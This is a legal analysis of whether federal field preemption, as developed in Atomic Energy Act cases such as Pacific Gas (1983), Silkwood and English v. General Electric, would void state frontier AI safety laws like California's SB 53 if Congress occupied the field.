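# Field preemption of state frontier AI safety laws: the nuclear analogy

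## The argument from nuclear law and the doctrine behind it

Field preemption is a doctrine of US constitutional law that bars states from regulating a subject Congress has reserved to the federal government. For example, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 (AEA), only the federal government may regulate the radiation hazards of nuclear power, and a state law aimed at those hazards can be void even if it contradicts no federal rule. States have begun to pass laws on the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, and members of Congress have proposed replacing such laws with federal ones. If Congress reserved AI safety to the federal government, would California's SB 53 be preempted as state nuclear safety laws have been? Congress had not done so as of early December 2026, so any answer is conditional.

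SB 53 requires the largest developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, but sets a shorter deadline for incident reports and requires large developers to keep ownership information on file with a state agency. Illinois's SB 315, which was awaiting signature in mid-2026, would add independent third-party audits. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's 2026 comparison of these texts with a federal draft, summarizes their definitions of catastrophic risk as covering certain risks of death, serious injury or major property damage from a single incident involving a frontier model.

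Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, list nuclear power among the technologies for which Congress has long thought federal expertise essential. They see a similar need for that expertise in dealing with the development of general-purpose AI models and the extreme risks those models pose. Their argument is about what Congress should do, and if Congress did act, the effect on SB 53 would depend on preemption doctrine.

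### Three kinds of preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power* (Heflin, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, sets out the three classes of preemption that courts use.

Express preemption occurs when Congress states in a statute which state laws it displaces. Heflin's example is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which supersedes "any and all State laws" insofar as they relate to the employee benefit plans it covers. A more recent example is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would impose a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of an AI model.

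Conflict preemption needs no such clause. It applies when nobody can obey both the state and the federal law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. In 2010, for example, Arizona made it a crime for immigrants without work authorization to look for a job. Congress had chosen to impose civil but not criminal penalties on such workers, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in 2012 that Arizona's criminal penalty was an obstacle to that approach.

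In field preemption, only the federal government may regulate a subject, and any state law within that subject is invalid. The Arizona statute also made it a state offense to break the federal rules on registering as an alien. That provision was invalid because Congress had occupied the field of alien registration.

The Supreme Court has cautioned that these classes are not "rigidly distinct". In all of them, courts ask what Congress meant to do. As Adkins, Pepper and Sykes note in *Federal Preemption*, another Congressional Research Service report, the Court calls congressional purpose the "ultimate touchstone" in both express and implied cases.

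### How a court recognizes an occupied field

When Congress has not spelled out how far a statute displaces state law, a court has to infer it. The usual starting point is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp.* (1947). In 1944 the Rice partnership, a grain dealer, alleged in a complaint to the Illinois Commerce Commission that the warehousemen storing its grain charged excessive rates, favored the federal government as a customer, mixed good public grain with their own inferior grain, and operated without a state license. The warehousemen held federal licenses under the United States Warehouse Act and replied that the Act had ended the Commission's authority over these matters.

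Justice Douglas's opinion began with a presumption in the states' favor. Because states had traditionally regulated warehouses, the Court assumed that Congress had left their "historic police powers" (their general authority to protect health, safety and welfare) alone unless displacing them was its "clear and manifest purpose". Douglas then described what could prove such a purpose. The federal scheme may be so pervasive that a court can reasonably infer that Congress left the states no room to add to it. The federal interest may be so dominant that a court will assume it excludes state laws on the subject. The object of the federal law and the character of the duties it creates may also show that purpose. Douglas's fourth sign, a state policy whose results are inconsistent with the federal objective, looks more like conflict preemption. When the Court restated the tests in 1983, in the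 leading nuclear case, it used the first three to identify occupied fields and dealt separately with state laws that obstruct federal objectives.

The history of the Warehouse Act overcame the presumption in Illinois's favor. The original 1916 Act was subordinate to state warehouse law, but in 1931 Congress made the Secretary of Agriculture's authority over federal licensees "exclusive". The Senate committee explained that a licensee could then operate "without regard to State acts". The Court therefore held that a state may not act on a matter that the federal Act regulates "in any way", even if the federal rule is weaker. In *Rice*, the Court applied this test matter by matter. Nine of the matters in Rice's complaint, including rates, discrimination and the state license, were beyond the Commission's reach. Illinois could still require state approval of the warehousemen's contracts with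 affiliates, their dealings with other utilities, and their issues of securities, because Congress had adopted no policy on those three matters.

Justice Frankfurter, joined by Justice Rutledge, dissented. Frankfurter thought the majority had uprooted a large body of state law that did not conflict with anything the Secretary did, and that the word "exclusive" could just as well mean that states must keep off the Secretary's own limited functions. That two justices held this reasonable view despite the word "exclusive" suggests that a federal AI statute with vaguer language would leave considerable room for argument. The Court's use of the presumption is also uncertain, since Adkins, Pepper and Sykes write only that the Court has "at times" applied it.

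### Why copying the federal rule does not help

Field preemption is the most restrictive of the three kinds for states. A state can usually avoid a conflict by rewriting its law to match the federal one, but in an occupied field even a matching state law is preempted.

In *Rice*, Illinois's side argued that state regulation could overlap with federal regulation without harm. The state commission might lower a warehouseman's rates, or stop warehousemen from trading in grain while storing other people's, and either step could strengthen the federal scheme. The Court conceded that this argument had "great plausibility" at first glance, but rejected it. It reasoned that a licensee who met the federal requirements had done everything that anyone could demand, so a state could not require "more or additional things".

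Arizona went further and adopted the federal standards as its own, making it a state offense to violate federal registration requirements. The state argued that its provision was not preempted because it had the same aim and content as federal law. In *Arizona v. United States*, Justice Kennedy answered that in an occupied field "even complementary state regulation is impermissible". The practical concern was that if Arizona could prosecute federal registration violations, every other state could too, even when federal officials had decided that prosecution would be unwise.

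Incident reporting illustrates what this could mean for AI. The Great American AI Act draft would give developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, which matches California's deadline, while New York and Illinois set 72 hours. A developer that reports an ordinary incident within 72 hours satisfies all of them. Because it would be possible to comply with both New York law and such a federal statute, a challenger relying on conflict preemption would have to show that the shorter deadline obstructs some federal aim. If Congress had instead occupied the field of incident reporting, New York's deadline would be preempted simply because it regulates that field, and so would California's, even though it is identical to the federal one. No court has ruled on such a case, so this result is an inference from *Rice* and *Arizona*, though a fairly direct one.

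### How Congress divided nuclear power with the states

Nuclear technology is unusual in that the federal government originally owned it. Enrico Fermi demonstrated the first reactor in 1942. In 1946 Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act and created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The use, control and ownership of nuclear technology remained a federal monopoly until 1954. Heflin attributes the monopoly mainly to concern about military uses.

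The AEA of 1954 let private companies build, own and operate commercial reactors under AEC licenses and supervision. Only the AEC could license the possession, transfer and use of nuclear materials, and on those subjects "no role was left for the States", as the U.S. Supreme Court put it in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). But Congress gave the AEC no authority over the generation of electricity itself, or over whether a particular plant was worth building. States had been deciding such questions for decades, and section 271 of the Act preserved their authority over the generation, sale and transmission of nuclear power.

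The *Pacific Gas* Court repeated the presumption from *Rice* because states had long regulated electric utilities, but it also read the AEA against the background of the federal monopoly. Neither history closely matches AI's. Private companies built frontier models, which were never under a federal monopoly, and states passed their frontier laws before Congress had passed any.

In 1959 Congress added section 274, which allowed the AEC to hand over the regulation of certain nuclear materials to states that signed agreements with it. The AEC had to keep control of some activities, above all the construction and operation of reactors. Subsection (k), codified in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, is a savings clause, a provision that identifies what state authority a federal statute leaves in place. Under it, section 274 does not affect any power states and localities have to regulate "for purposes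 other than protection against radiation hazards".

The clause preserves state authority to regulate for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards, but it contains no prohibition. Any bar on states regulating against those hazards has to come from the rest of the Act or from the clause's negative implication. The clause also sorts state laws by their purpose, rather than by the activity they regulate or how much they cost a reactor operator. Much of the later litigation is about how literally to read the reference to purpose.

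In the last change, in 1974, Congress abolished the AEC and transferred its licensing and regulatory powers to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The AEC had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Fu and Phillips-Robins connect its replacement to mounting concern about safety after a fatal reactor accident in Idaho in 1961 and a partial meltdown in Michigan in 1966. The division between federal and state authority remained in place.

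### The argument in three premises

With these pieces in place, the argument from nuclear law to SB 53 runs as follows:

1. Congress occupies the field of AI safety.
2. A state law belongs to an occupied field if its purpose is the one that Congress has reserved to the federal government.
3. SB 53's purpose is safety.

Therefore SB 53 is void.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true and "safety" means the same thing throughout. The sections below test each premise and find that they are not equally well supported.

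Federal occupation of the field is, for now, hypothetical. Even if Congress does act on AI, it might stop well short of preempting the whole field. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress rarely preempts an entire policy area and more often gives the federal and state governments separate or overlapping responsibilities.

The rule about purpose rests on cases about the AEA and on the text of section 274(k), and it is not a general rule of field preemption. In *Rice*, the Court compared the subjects Illinois regulated with those Congress had regulated, and Illinois's reasons did not affect the result. A federal AI statute without language like that of section 274(k) might therefore give courts no purpose test to apply. That would not necessarily help California. If Congress reserved a subject such as the management of catastrophic risk from frontier models, SB 53 would fall within the preempted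 field whatever its sponsors intended.

SB 53 is built around catastrophic risk, so its purpose can easily be called safety. But it is harder to determine whether this is the same safety purpose that Congress would have reserved for federal regulation. The AEA's reserved purpose is narrower than "safety", since section 274(k) refers only to radiation hazards, and a federal AI statute might be just as specific.

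States have won some of the nuclear preemption cases. California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a means of permanently disposing of high-level waste, and in 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban because it accepted that California's purpose was economic. The Court also upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), though without a majority opinion. Vermont lost in *Entergy v. Shumlin* (2013), where the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit struck down two statutes that made the continued operation of the Vermont Yankee plant depend on the legislature's approval. The court found that the legislature had acted mainly out of concern for radiological safety.

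In these cases, preemption did not depend on how much the state interfered. California's law has amounted to a moratorium on new reactors, and Heflin reported it still in force in 2023. Minnesota's own limits on a plant's radioactive discharges were much milder, but the Eighth Circuit struck them down in 1971, and the Supreme Court affirmed without an opinion.

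## State purpose as the boundary of the federal field: Pacific Gas and Electric (1983)

In the first federal appeals court decision on how far the AEA displaces state law, the state's purpose was clear because Minnesota openly defended its rules as protection for public health. Northern States Power Company was building a nuclear plant on the Mississippi River near Monticello under an AEC permit. It also applied to the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency for a waste disposal permit. The agency issued one in May 1969, but with monitoring requirements and with limits on radioactive liquids and gases that were substantially stricter than the AEC's. The company sued three months later.

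In the Eighth Circuit's *Northern States Power Company v. the State of Minnesota* (1971), both sides agreed that the AEA did not expressly make federal authority over these discharges exclusive, and the plant could have complied with both sets of limits. The court therefore had to decide whether Congress had implicitly occupied the field. Judge Matthes concluded that it had, relying mainly on section 274, the 1959 amendment that allows states to take over some nuclear regulation by agreement. Subsection (b) recognizes a state's authority over radiation hazards for as long as such an agreement lasts, which would be pointless if states had that authority anyway. Minnesota argued that subsection (c), which keeps reactors under AEC control, only stopped the AEC from giving up its own authority, and that a state could still regulate alongside it. Matthes disagreed, partly because subsection (k)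 preserves state regulation "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". He reasoned that those words would have been "meaningless and unnecessary" unless federal authority over radiation hazards was exclusive.

The 1959 committee report supported this reading. It ruled out "dual or concurrent jurisdiction" over the radiation hazards of nuclear materials, but explained that subsection (k) preserved state power over AEC licensees for "manifold health, safety, and economic purposes other than radiation protection". The committee evidently saw safety as divided between the federal and state governments. Matthes also gave a practical reason for exclusive federal control. Congress had charged the AEC with balancing industrial progress against safety, and stricter state limits might stifle nuclear power.

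Judge Van Oosterhout dissented, pointing to a 1959 hearing at which the committee's counsel asked an AEC lawyer whether the bill should expressly preempt state regulation of reactors, and mentioned Minnesota's rules as an example. The AEC lawyer replied that it was practically impossible to define where preemption would begin and end, and that it might be better to leave such details to the courts. Van Oosterhout concluded from this that Congress had known about the problem and declined to solve it.

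The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the Eighth Circuit's decision against Minnesota in 1972, but later warned that it had not adopted the Eighth Circuit's reasoning by doing so. In 1977 Congress authorized states to regulate radioactive air pollutants from nuclear plants, which restored part of the authority Minnesota had lost in the case.

### California's moratorium and the economic case for it

California's law was harder to classify because it set no limit on what a reactor could emit. It concerned spent fuel, which is intensely radioactive. Utilities stored this fuel in pools of water at the reactor site. They had built the pools for short-term use, expecting to have the fuel reprocessed, but reprocessing did not develop as they had hoped. By 1983 about 8,000 metric tons of spent fuel had accumulated across the country, and government studies warned that reactors might have to shut down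 when their pools filled.

In 1976 California amended the Warren-Alquist Act, its law on certifying power plants. One new section imposed the moratorium, which would last until the state's Energy Commission found that a demonstrated means of permanently disposing of nuclear waste existed and that the responsible federal agency had approved it. The commission had to report that finding to the legislature, which could nullify it. Another section required the commission to check that each plant would have enough interim storage for its spent fuel. Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison sued in 1978. The Supreme Court declined to rule on the storage section, since nobody could know whether the commission would ever find a plant's storage inadequate. It did rule on the moratorium, because utilities needed 12 to 14 years to plan a plant and would have to spend millions of dollars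 before learning whether they could build it.

California argued that the moratorium addressed an economic problem. The State Assembly committee that proposed it had called the waste problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". Without a disposal method, the fuel cycle had a "clog" that could make costs unpredictable or force reactors to close.

At the Supreme Court oral argument in *Pacific Gas and Electric Company v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Development* (1983), Laurence Tribe, representing California, explained why the state considered radioactive waste an economic problem. He argued that federal regulators could safely keep licensing reactors without a disposal site because they could always order the reactors to shut down. A shutdown would protect the public from radiation, but Californians would lose the electricity and pay higher rates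 for a substitute. Louis Claiborne, arguing for the federal government on the utilities' side, doubted that this was really about cost, since a disposal site would not make nuclear electricity any cheaper to produce. He conceded that a state could reject nuclear plants because their electricity was too expensive, but argued that California, in fearing shutdowns, was second-guessing the federal judgment that there was no such disposal problem.

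### The field and the purpose test

All nine justices voted to uphold the moratorium, which surprised many observers, according to the editors' summary of *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock 1983). Justice White wrote for seven of them. He began with the division of authority described in the previous section, under which the federal government regulates radiological safety and the states decide questions of "need, reliability, cost, and other related state concerns." To support this reading, he noted that the NRC did not consider whether a plant was a good investment and had recently repealed its rules on the finances of utilities that wanted to build one. If states could not consider these questions either, nobody would, and White found it "almost inconceivable" that Congress had wanted such a gap.

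California's lawyers accepted that a state may not regulate the safety of a nuclear plant, but they also argued that it may refuse to allow new plants until the federal government has satisfied the state's safety concerns. White rejected this argument because the federal government "has occupied the entire field of nuclear safety concerns", apart from limited powers that Congress had expressly ceded to the states. A moratorium "grounded in safety concerns", he wrote, "falls squarely within the prohibited field". He added that such a moratorium would contradict the NRC's judgment that construction could proceed, and would obstruct the AEA's aim of making nuclear technology safe enough for widespread use.

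This became known as the purpose test, under which a state law falls within the federal field if the state enacted it to protect against radiation hazards. White also stressed that the moratorium did not regulate how plants were built or operated, which a state could not do even for reasons unrelated to safety. The state's purpose was decisive in *Pacific Gas* because California was deciding whether to have new plants at all, which states may do for economic reasons.

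### Why the Court did not look behind the avowed purpose

White accepted the Ninth Circuit's conclusion that the moratorium's purpose was economic. The appeals court had compared the moratorium with Proposition 15, an initiative on California's June 1976 ballot. Proposition 15 would have required the state to judge whether a disposal method was safe, whereas the moratorium left that judgment to the federal government and depended only on whether an approved method existed.

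The utilities argued that this economic purpose was not the real one. They pointed out that the moratorium would end once there was an approved technology, however expensive it was. White answered that nobody could estimate the cost until the federal government had settled on a method, and that an available method would largely remove the fear of shutdowns. The utilities also asked why California had not banned its utilities from building nuclear plants in other states. White saw no sign that any utility was planning to do so. Finally, the utilities pointed out that the state's Public Utilities Commission could already reject uneconomic plants one at a time. White replied that the waste problem was the same for every plant, so the legislature could decide the matter for all of them together.

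The utilities' evidence that was hardest to answer was the moratorium's origin. The legislature had passed the 1976 amendments as an alternative to Proposition 15, and they would not have taken effect if voters had adopted the initiative. Proposition 15's stated reason was the threat of harm to California's land and people. A companion law ordered a study of whether building reactors underground was necessary for "enhancing the public health and safety". Justice White's "short answer" was that these other laws were not before the Court, that voters had rejected Proposition 15, and that neither the initiative nor the companion provisions could "taint" the moratorium.

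That answer keeps the laws legally separate but does little to show that their supporters had different motives. A legislature that offers voters an alternative to a safety initiative may well share some of the concerns behind it. White conceded that the evidence was open to "varying interpretation" and gave two reasons for not pursuing it further.

Justice White observed that legislative motive is hard to establish, since one legislator's reason for voting for a bill need not be the reason scores of others did. He also thought the inquiry would be "particularly pointless" in this case, because California could already stop new nuclear plants by refusing, on economic grounds, to certify that the public needed them, and it would keep that power even if the Court struck down the moratorium. If states misused that power, it was for Congress to respond. The Court therefore accepted California's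 "avowed economic purpose".

The second reason depends on states' traditional power over electric utilities, so it would apply poorly to AI. SB 53 does not build on an established state power to decide whether the public needs a new model, so a court that applied the purpose test to it would have less reason than White did to consider an inquiry into motive pointless. This is an inference from his reasoning, since *Pacific Gas* did not address a state without such a power.

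### The two conflict arguments

The moratorium's acceptable purpose took it out of the occupied field but did not protect it from conflict preemption. White cited an Arizona law that had denied driving privileges to motorists with unpaid accident judgments, even after bankruptcy had discharged the debts. Arizona aimed to deter irresponsible driving, but the Court had held the law preempted in 1971 because it conflicted with the federal Bankruptcy Act. The utilities and the federal government argued that California's moratorium conflicted with federal law in two ways.

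One alleged conflict was with federal decisions about nuclear waste. In 1977 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had asked the NRC to stop licensing reactors until it determined that a method of permanent disposal existed. The NRC refused. White reasoned that the NRC had decided only that it was safe to proceed, not whether building a plant made economic sense. Since the NRC could not force a utility to build a plant, a utility could comply with both the federal decision and the moratorium. California had also left the federal government to choose and license disposal technology.

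President Reagan signed the Nuclear Waste Policy Act ten days before the oral argument. The Act created a program for building permanent repositories, and the utilities took it as further evidence that Congress wanted nuclear power to go ahead. But the Senate had adopted an amendment under which the Act itself would have satisfied any legal requirement for an approved disposal technology. The House removed that language, and the bill's manager explained that the aim was "to insure that there be no preemption". White was normally reluctant to draw conclusions from what Congress had failed to enact, but here he thought it improper to give the Act a meaning that Congress had considered and rejected.

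The other argument was that the moratorium frustrated Congress's goal of promoting nuclear power. White agreed that promotion was still a primary purpose of the AEA, and rejected the Ninth Circuit's suggestion that Congress had changed its outlook since 1974. But Congress had not sought to promote nuclear power "at all costs", and had left states free to choose between nuclear and fossil fuel plants on economic grounds. He admitted that the argument had "considerable force", but concluded that states still had enough authority to slow or even stop the development of nuclear power "for economic reasons".

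### Blackmun's case for ignoring motive

Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Stevens, agreed that California should win, but thought the majority was wrong to say that a moratorium with a safety purpose would be void. He noted that the Court did not need to decide that question because it had found California's purpose to be economic. He therefore called the statement dictum, which does not bind later courts as a holding does.

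Blackmun defined the federal field more narrowly. He thought Congress had occupied only the question of how to build and operate a nuclear plant to protect against radiation hazards, and had left the states to decide whether to have new plants. He used White's own argument about a regulatory gap against him. The NRC evaluates the dangers of nuclear power, but it does not weigh them against the risks, costs and benefits of a state's other sources of electricity. If a state could not consider those dangers when choosing among sources, no public body would make the full comparison, and the decision might fall to the utility that wanted to build the plant.

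Blackmun also saw no conflict between federal law and a moratorium based on safety. The NRC had said construction could proceed, but neither the NRC nor Congress had ordered any state to allow it. Congress had made nuclear power available as an option, and a state could decline it "for any reason". He wrote that a ban would be valid even if its authors feared "a core meltdown or other nuclear catastrophe".

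Blackmun's view would also have spared courts what he called "the elusive test of legislative motive". But it would not have helped Minnesota in *Northern States*, because limits on discharges concern how a plant operates. Blackmun would thus have drawn the line based on what a state decides, with much less weight on its reasons. Only one other justice accepted this view in 1983.

### Two states with the same moratorium

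The purpose test can produce strange results. Suppose two states pass word-for-word copies of California's moratorium. The first state's committee report warns that reactors may have to close and that electricity rates will rise, while the second state's report warns of accidents at waste storage sites. Under *Pacific Gas*, only the first law is valid.

The two laws affect utilities in the same way, blocking the same plants and expiring on the same federal decision. They also interfere equally with Congress's goal of promoting nuclear power, since, as Blackmun pointed out, how much a law interferes does not depend on "the motives of its framers". White argued that a safety moratorium would contradict the NRC's judgment, but a utility could comply with both state and federal law in either state, so his argument distinguishes the two laws only if the legislature's reasons count. The first state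 wins under the Court's holding, while the second loses under White's statement about safety moratoria, which Blackmun considered dictum.

The problem came up again in 2018, when the Supreme Court heard the case about Virginia's uranium mining ban. Liesman (2019), in *Swords into Plowshares*, reports that Justice Kagan asked the mining company's lawyer whether two states "with exactly the same statutes" could get different results because their legislative histories differed. The Regulatory Review describes a similar criticism in Justice Gorsuch's 2019 opinion, that whether a law survived would depend on whether a legislator had confessed to an improper motive.

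The objection is that such a rule rewards careful drafting. Legislators who fear accidents could commission a study of electricity rates, avoid mentioning radiation and pass the same moratorium that would be preempted if they stated their fears openly. Later courts have sometimes examined the evidence of motive more closely, as the Second Circuit did in *Entergy v. Shumlin*, but this also gives legislators a reason to avoid discussing safety.

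Still, drafting could not have achieved everything California's anti-nuclear campaigners wanted. Proposition 15 would have let the state reject a disposal method it considered unsafe, even one with federal approval. The moratorium left out that power, and the Ninth Circuit relied on this difference when it classified the law as economic. A state that insisted on judging a method's safety itself would find it much harder to present its law as a response to rising costs, whatever it wrote in its committee reports.

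The best defense of the purpose test is that section 274(k) itself refers to the purposes of state regulation, so Congress made purpose relevant. Liesman argues that a court that looks only at the activity a state regulates disregards a "plain instruction" to ask why the state is regulating it. The Justice Department's brief in *Nielson v. Private Fuel Storage* also cites section 274(k) to argue that the AEA preempts state laws whose purpose is to protect against radiation hazards. On this view, the two moratoria are treated differently because Congress gave judgments about radiation safety to an expert federal agency and left judgments about cost to the states. A state that acts on its own judgment about radiation therefore crosses the line Congress drew, even if another state could have passed the same law for economic reasons.

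This defense is reasonable but not conclusive, because the clause prohibits nothing. White acknowledged that, taken alone, it limits only the preemptive effect of section 274. He and Matthes also relied on the rest of the AEA and its history. In the uranium case, Virginia went further and argued that the clause only warns courts not to presume that federal law has displaced state activities.

Even if purpose matters, a court could infer it from a law's wording and operation rather than from what legislators had in mind. Virginia's lawyers warned against equating a law's purpose with the "subjective intentions" of the legislature that passed it. A court taking this approach would treat the two identical moratoria alike. A carefully prepared committee report would no longer help a state, though the state could still write economic findings into the law itself. *Pacific Gas* did not limit the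 inquiry in this way, because both White and the Ninth Circuit relied on the State Assembly's report as well as on what the moratorium required.

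## Damages and whistleblower claims that survive inside the field

After *Pacific Gas*, a state could not order a nuclear plant to take more precautions against radiation than federal rules required. It was less clear whether a jury applying state law could award punitive damages against the plant's owner for a radiation leak when federal inspectors had found nothing seriously wrong. The prospect of paying millions of dollars for a leak gives an owner much the same reason to add precautions as a state regulation would. The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless allowed such an award less than a year later, and in 1990 it let a nuclear worker sue her employer under state law over retaliation, although the purpose test alone explains neither decision.

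### The contamination of Karen Silkwood

Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at a plant near Crescent, Oklahoma, where Kerr-McGee, under a federal license, made plutonium fuel pins for reactors. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted the facts in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984). On November 5, 1974, Silkwood was grinding and polishing plutonium samples in a glove box, a sealed enclosure that workers reach into through built-in gloves. A routine check found contamination on her hands, and a monitor then detected more on her arm, neck, hair and nostrils. Staff decontaminated her that day and again the next. On the third day she arrived at work highly contaminated, and a company squad went with her to her apartment and found contamination in several rooms. She went to the Los Alamos laboratory for tests, returned to work on November 13 and died that night in a car accident that the Court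 described as unrelated.

Karen Silkwood's father sued Kerr-McGee under Oklahoma tort law. The trial never established how the plutonium had reached her. Someone had put plutonium in her urine samples, but there was no evidence of who, and the jury rejected Kerr-McGee's allegation that she had taken plutonium from the plant to embarrass the company. An NRC official did not think Kerr-McGee was keeping radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", as federal rules required, but federal investigators of the incident found only one violation, a failure to record the dates of two urine samples.

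The trial judge told the jurors that federal standards did not bind them and that they should decide what counted as reasonable care in handling plutonium. The jury awarded $500,000 for personal injury, $5,000 for property damage and $10 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter rather than compensate. The Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit struck the personal injury award because it thought Oklahoma's workers' compensation law was the only remedy. It also held that federal law preempted the punitive award, and the Supreme Court reviewed that part of the decision.

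### What Congress assumed about lawsuits

The Court held, five to four, that federal law did not preempt the $10 million award. Justice White, who had also written *Pacific Gas*, wrote the majority opinion. Kerr-McGee argued that *Pacific Gas* settled the matter, because an award that punishes and deters unsafe handling of plutonium is a form of safety regulation. It quoted a 1959 labor case in which the Court had observed that "regulation can be as effectively exerted through an award of damages" as through an order. White did not dispute this, and he agreed that Congress had excluded the states because it doubted that they could handle such technical questions. That reason alone, he accepted, might rule out state remedies for radiation injuries too. But he found "ample evidence" that Congress had never meant to forbid such remedies.

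Part of that evidence was that Congress had not seriously considered removing state remedies in 1954 or 1959 and had created no federal remedy to replace them. White found it difficult to believe that Congress would, without comment, take away every means of going to court.

Better evidence came from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the federal scheme for paying claims after nuclear accidents. Companies considering entering the industry had feared that state-law suits could bankrupt them. Under the Act, the AEC could require an operator to carry up to $60 million in private financial protection. The government would cover the next $500 million, and the Act capped liability for any one accident at the total of $560 million. Congress would hardly have needed this scheme if the AEA had already abolished the lawsuits. According to the committee report, state law established the rights of injured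 people. In 1966 Congress considered whether state law protected victims well enough, and decided that operators could be required to waive certain defenses after a major accident. But the committee rejected a suggestion to replace state claims with a federal one.

The Price-Anderson Act did not cover Kerr-McGee's plant at the time of the contamination. White used the Act only to show what Congress had believed about state lawsuits when it knew that the AEC had exclusive authority over safety. He admitted "tension" between exclusive federal regulation and damages under state law, but concluded that Congress "intended to stand by both concepts". Punitive damages had long been part of state tort law, so Kerr-McGee had to show that Congress meant to exclude them. The company found no evidence of this, and the AEC's own standard insurance form referred to punitive claims.

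Under *Silkwood*, field preemption does not bar damages for radiation injuries, but conflict preemption still bars an award that is irreconcilable with federal standards or frustrates federal objectives. Justice White found no such conflict, since Kerr-McGee could pay both a federal fine and state damages, and Congress had not tried to promote nuclear power by denying victims adequate remedies.

### The dissents: punishment as regulation

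Justice Blackmun had objected to the purpose test in *Pacific Gas*, but in his *Silkwood* dissent he accepted it as settled and used it against the majority. He thought states could award compensatory damages because the NRC does not regulate the compensation of victims, and an operator that pays them can keep running its plant by federal standards. Punitive damages, he argued, are meant to change how the plant is run. The trial judge had told the jury to choose an amount that would deter Kerr-McGee and companies like it, and the jury's $10 million award was 100 times the largest fine the NRC could impose for a single violation. Blackmun predicted that an operator that met only the federal standard would face larger and larger awards until it adopted the jury's standard, which would then replace the federal one.

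Blackmun also thought the majority's reading would have absurd results. Since the government indemnified operators under Price-Anderson, it might have to pay the punitive damages after a large accident. And if Congress had left all of state tort law intact, a state judge could presumably close a plant as an unsafe nuisance, which Blackmun was sure the majority would not accept. White did not address injunctions, so *Silkwood* offers little support for a state court ordering changes at a plant instead of awarding money.

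Justice Powell wrote a second dissent, which all four dissenters joined. He objected that "lay juries" would now judge whether a federally licensed plant was safe, although Congress had considered that question too complex for state regulators. He also accused the majority of reversing the burden of proof by making the company find evidence that Congress had taken a power away from the states, when under *Pacific Gas* the states had kept only the safety powers that Congress "expressly ceded" to them.

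The dissenters were right that the award regulated safety, and White came close to conceding it. Their line between punitive and compensatory damages is harder to defend, because compensation also gives an operator a reason to prevent leaks, and a jury in a negligence case has to decide how careful the operator should have been. Blackmun answered that Congress had accepted strict liability (liability without fault) for major accidents, so a state that required proof of negligence was only making operators pay for less of the harm they caused. That answer is reasonable, but like White's argument, it depends on what Congress thought about liability. The Supreme Court later cited *Silkwood* in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008) when it rejected Exxon's argument that the Clean Water Act preempted punitive but not compensatory damages for economic loss.

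### Vera English's claim against General Electric

The next case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *English v. General Electric Co.* (1990), concerned a worker who complained about radiation but did not claim that it had injured her. Vera English was a laboratory technician at General Electric's nuclear fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina. According to the opinion, she complained to her managers and the NRC in February 1984 about several apparent safety violations, including co-workers' failure to clean up radioactive spills. When the company did not act, she left uranium from an earlier shift on a work table, outlined the contaminated areas in red tape, and showed her supervisor a few days later that they were still dirty. General Electric accused her of knowingly failing to clean up contamination, moved her to other work, and ended her employment in July.

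Section 210 of the federal Energy Reorganization Act, which Congress added in 1978, already prohibited nuclear employers from retaliating against workers who reported safety violations. A worker could complain to the Secretary of Labor, who could order reinstatement with back pay and compensation. An administrative law judge found that General Electric had violated section 210, but the Secretary dismissed English's complaint because it was filed after the 30-day deadline.

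English then sued under North Carolina law for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She alleged that the company had removed her from the laboratory under guard "as if she were a criminal", kept her under constant surveillance and isolated her from co-workers even at lunch. Two lower courts ruled that federal law preempted the claim because it conflicted with section 210, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed.

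Blackmun, this time writing for the whole Court, rejected three supposed conflicts. Section 210 does not protect a worker who deliberately causes a safety violation, but this exception limits only the federal remedy, and the administrative law judge had found that English caused no deliberate violation. The section also does not generally authorize the Secretary to award punitive damages, but states may ordinarily impose more liability than federal law does. General Electric also argued that workers with a state remedy would not bother with the 30-day federal procedure, so federal agencies would learn of fewer violations. Blackmun thought the argument had "some force" but was too speculative. Retaliation often follows a complaint to a federal agency, which already knows about the problem as a result.

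### The origin of the effect test

General Electric also argued that everything section 210 covers belongs to the federal field of nuclear safety. Blackmun replied that the field would then include even state criminal law as applied to an employer who hired thugs to beat up a whistleblower. He considered the section's main purpose to be protecting employees, and noted that Congress had put the Department of Labor, not the NRC, in charge of it.

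English and the federal government, which supported her, proposed a much smaller field, containing only state laws with a safety rationale. North Carolina's rule would have fallen outside it because the rule's purpose was to protect people from outrageous abuse. Blackmun rejected this definition because, as White had stressed in *Pacific Gas*, a state may not regulate how a plant is built or operated even for reasons unrelated to safety. He concluded that a state law's purpose defines one part of the field and its "actual effect on nuclear safety" defines another.

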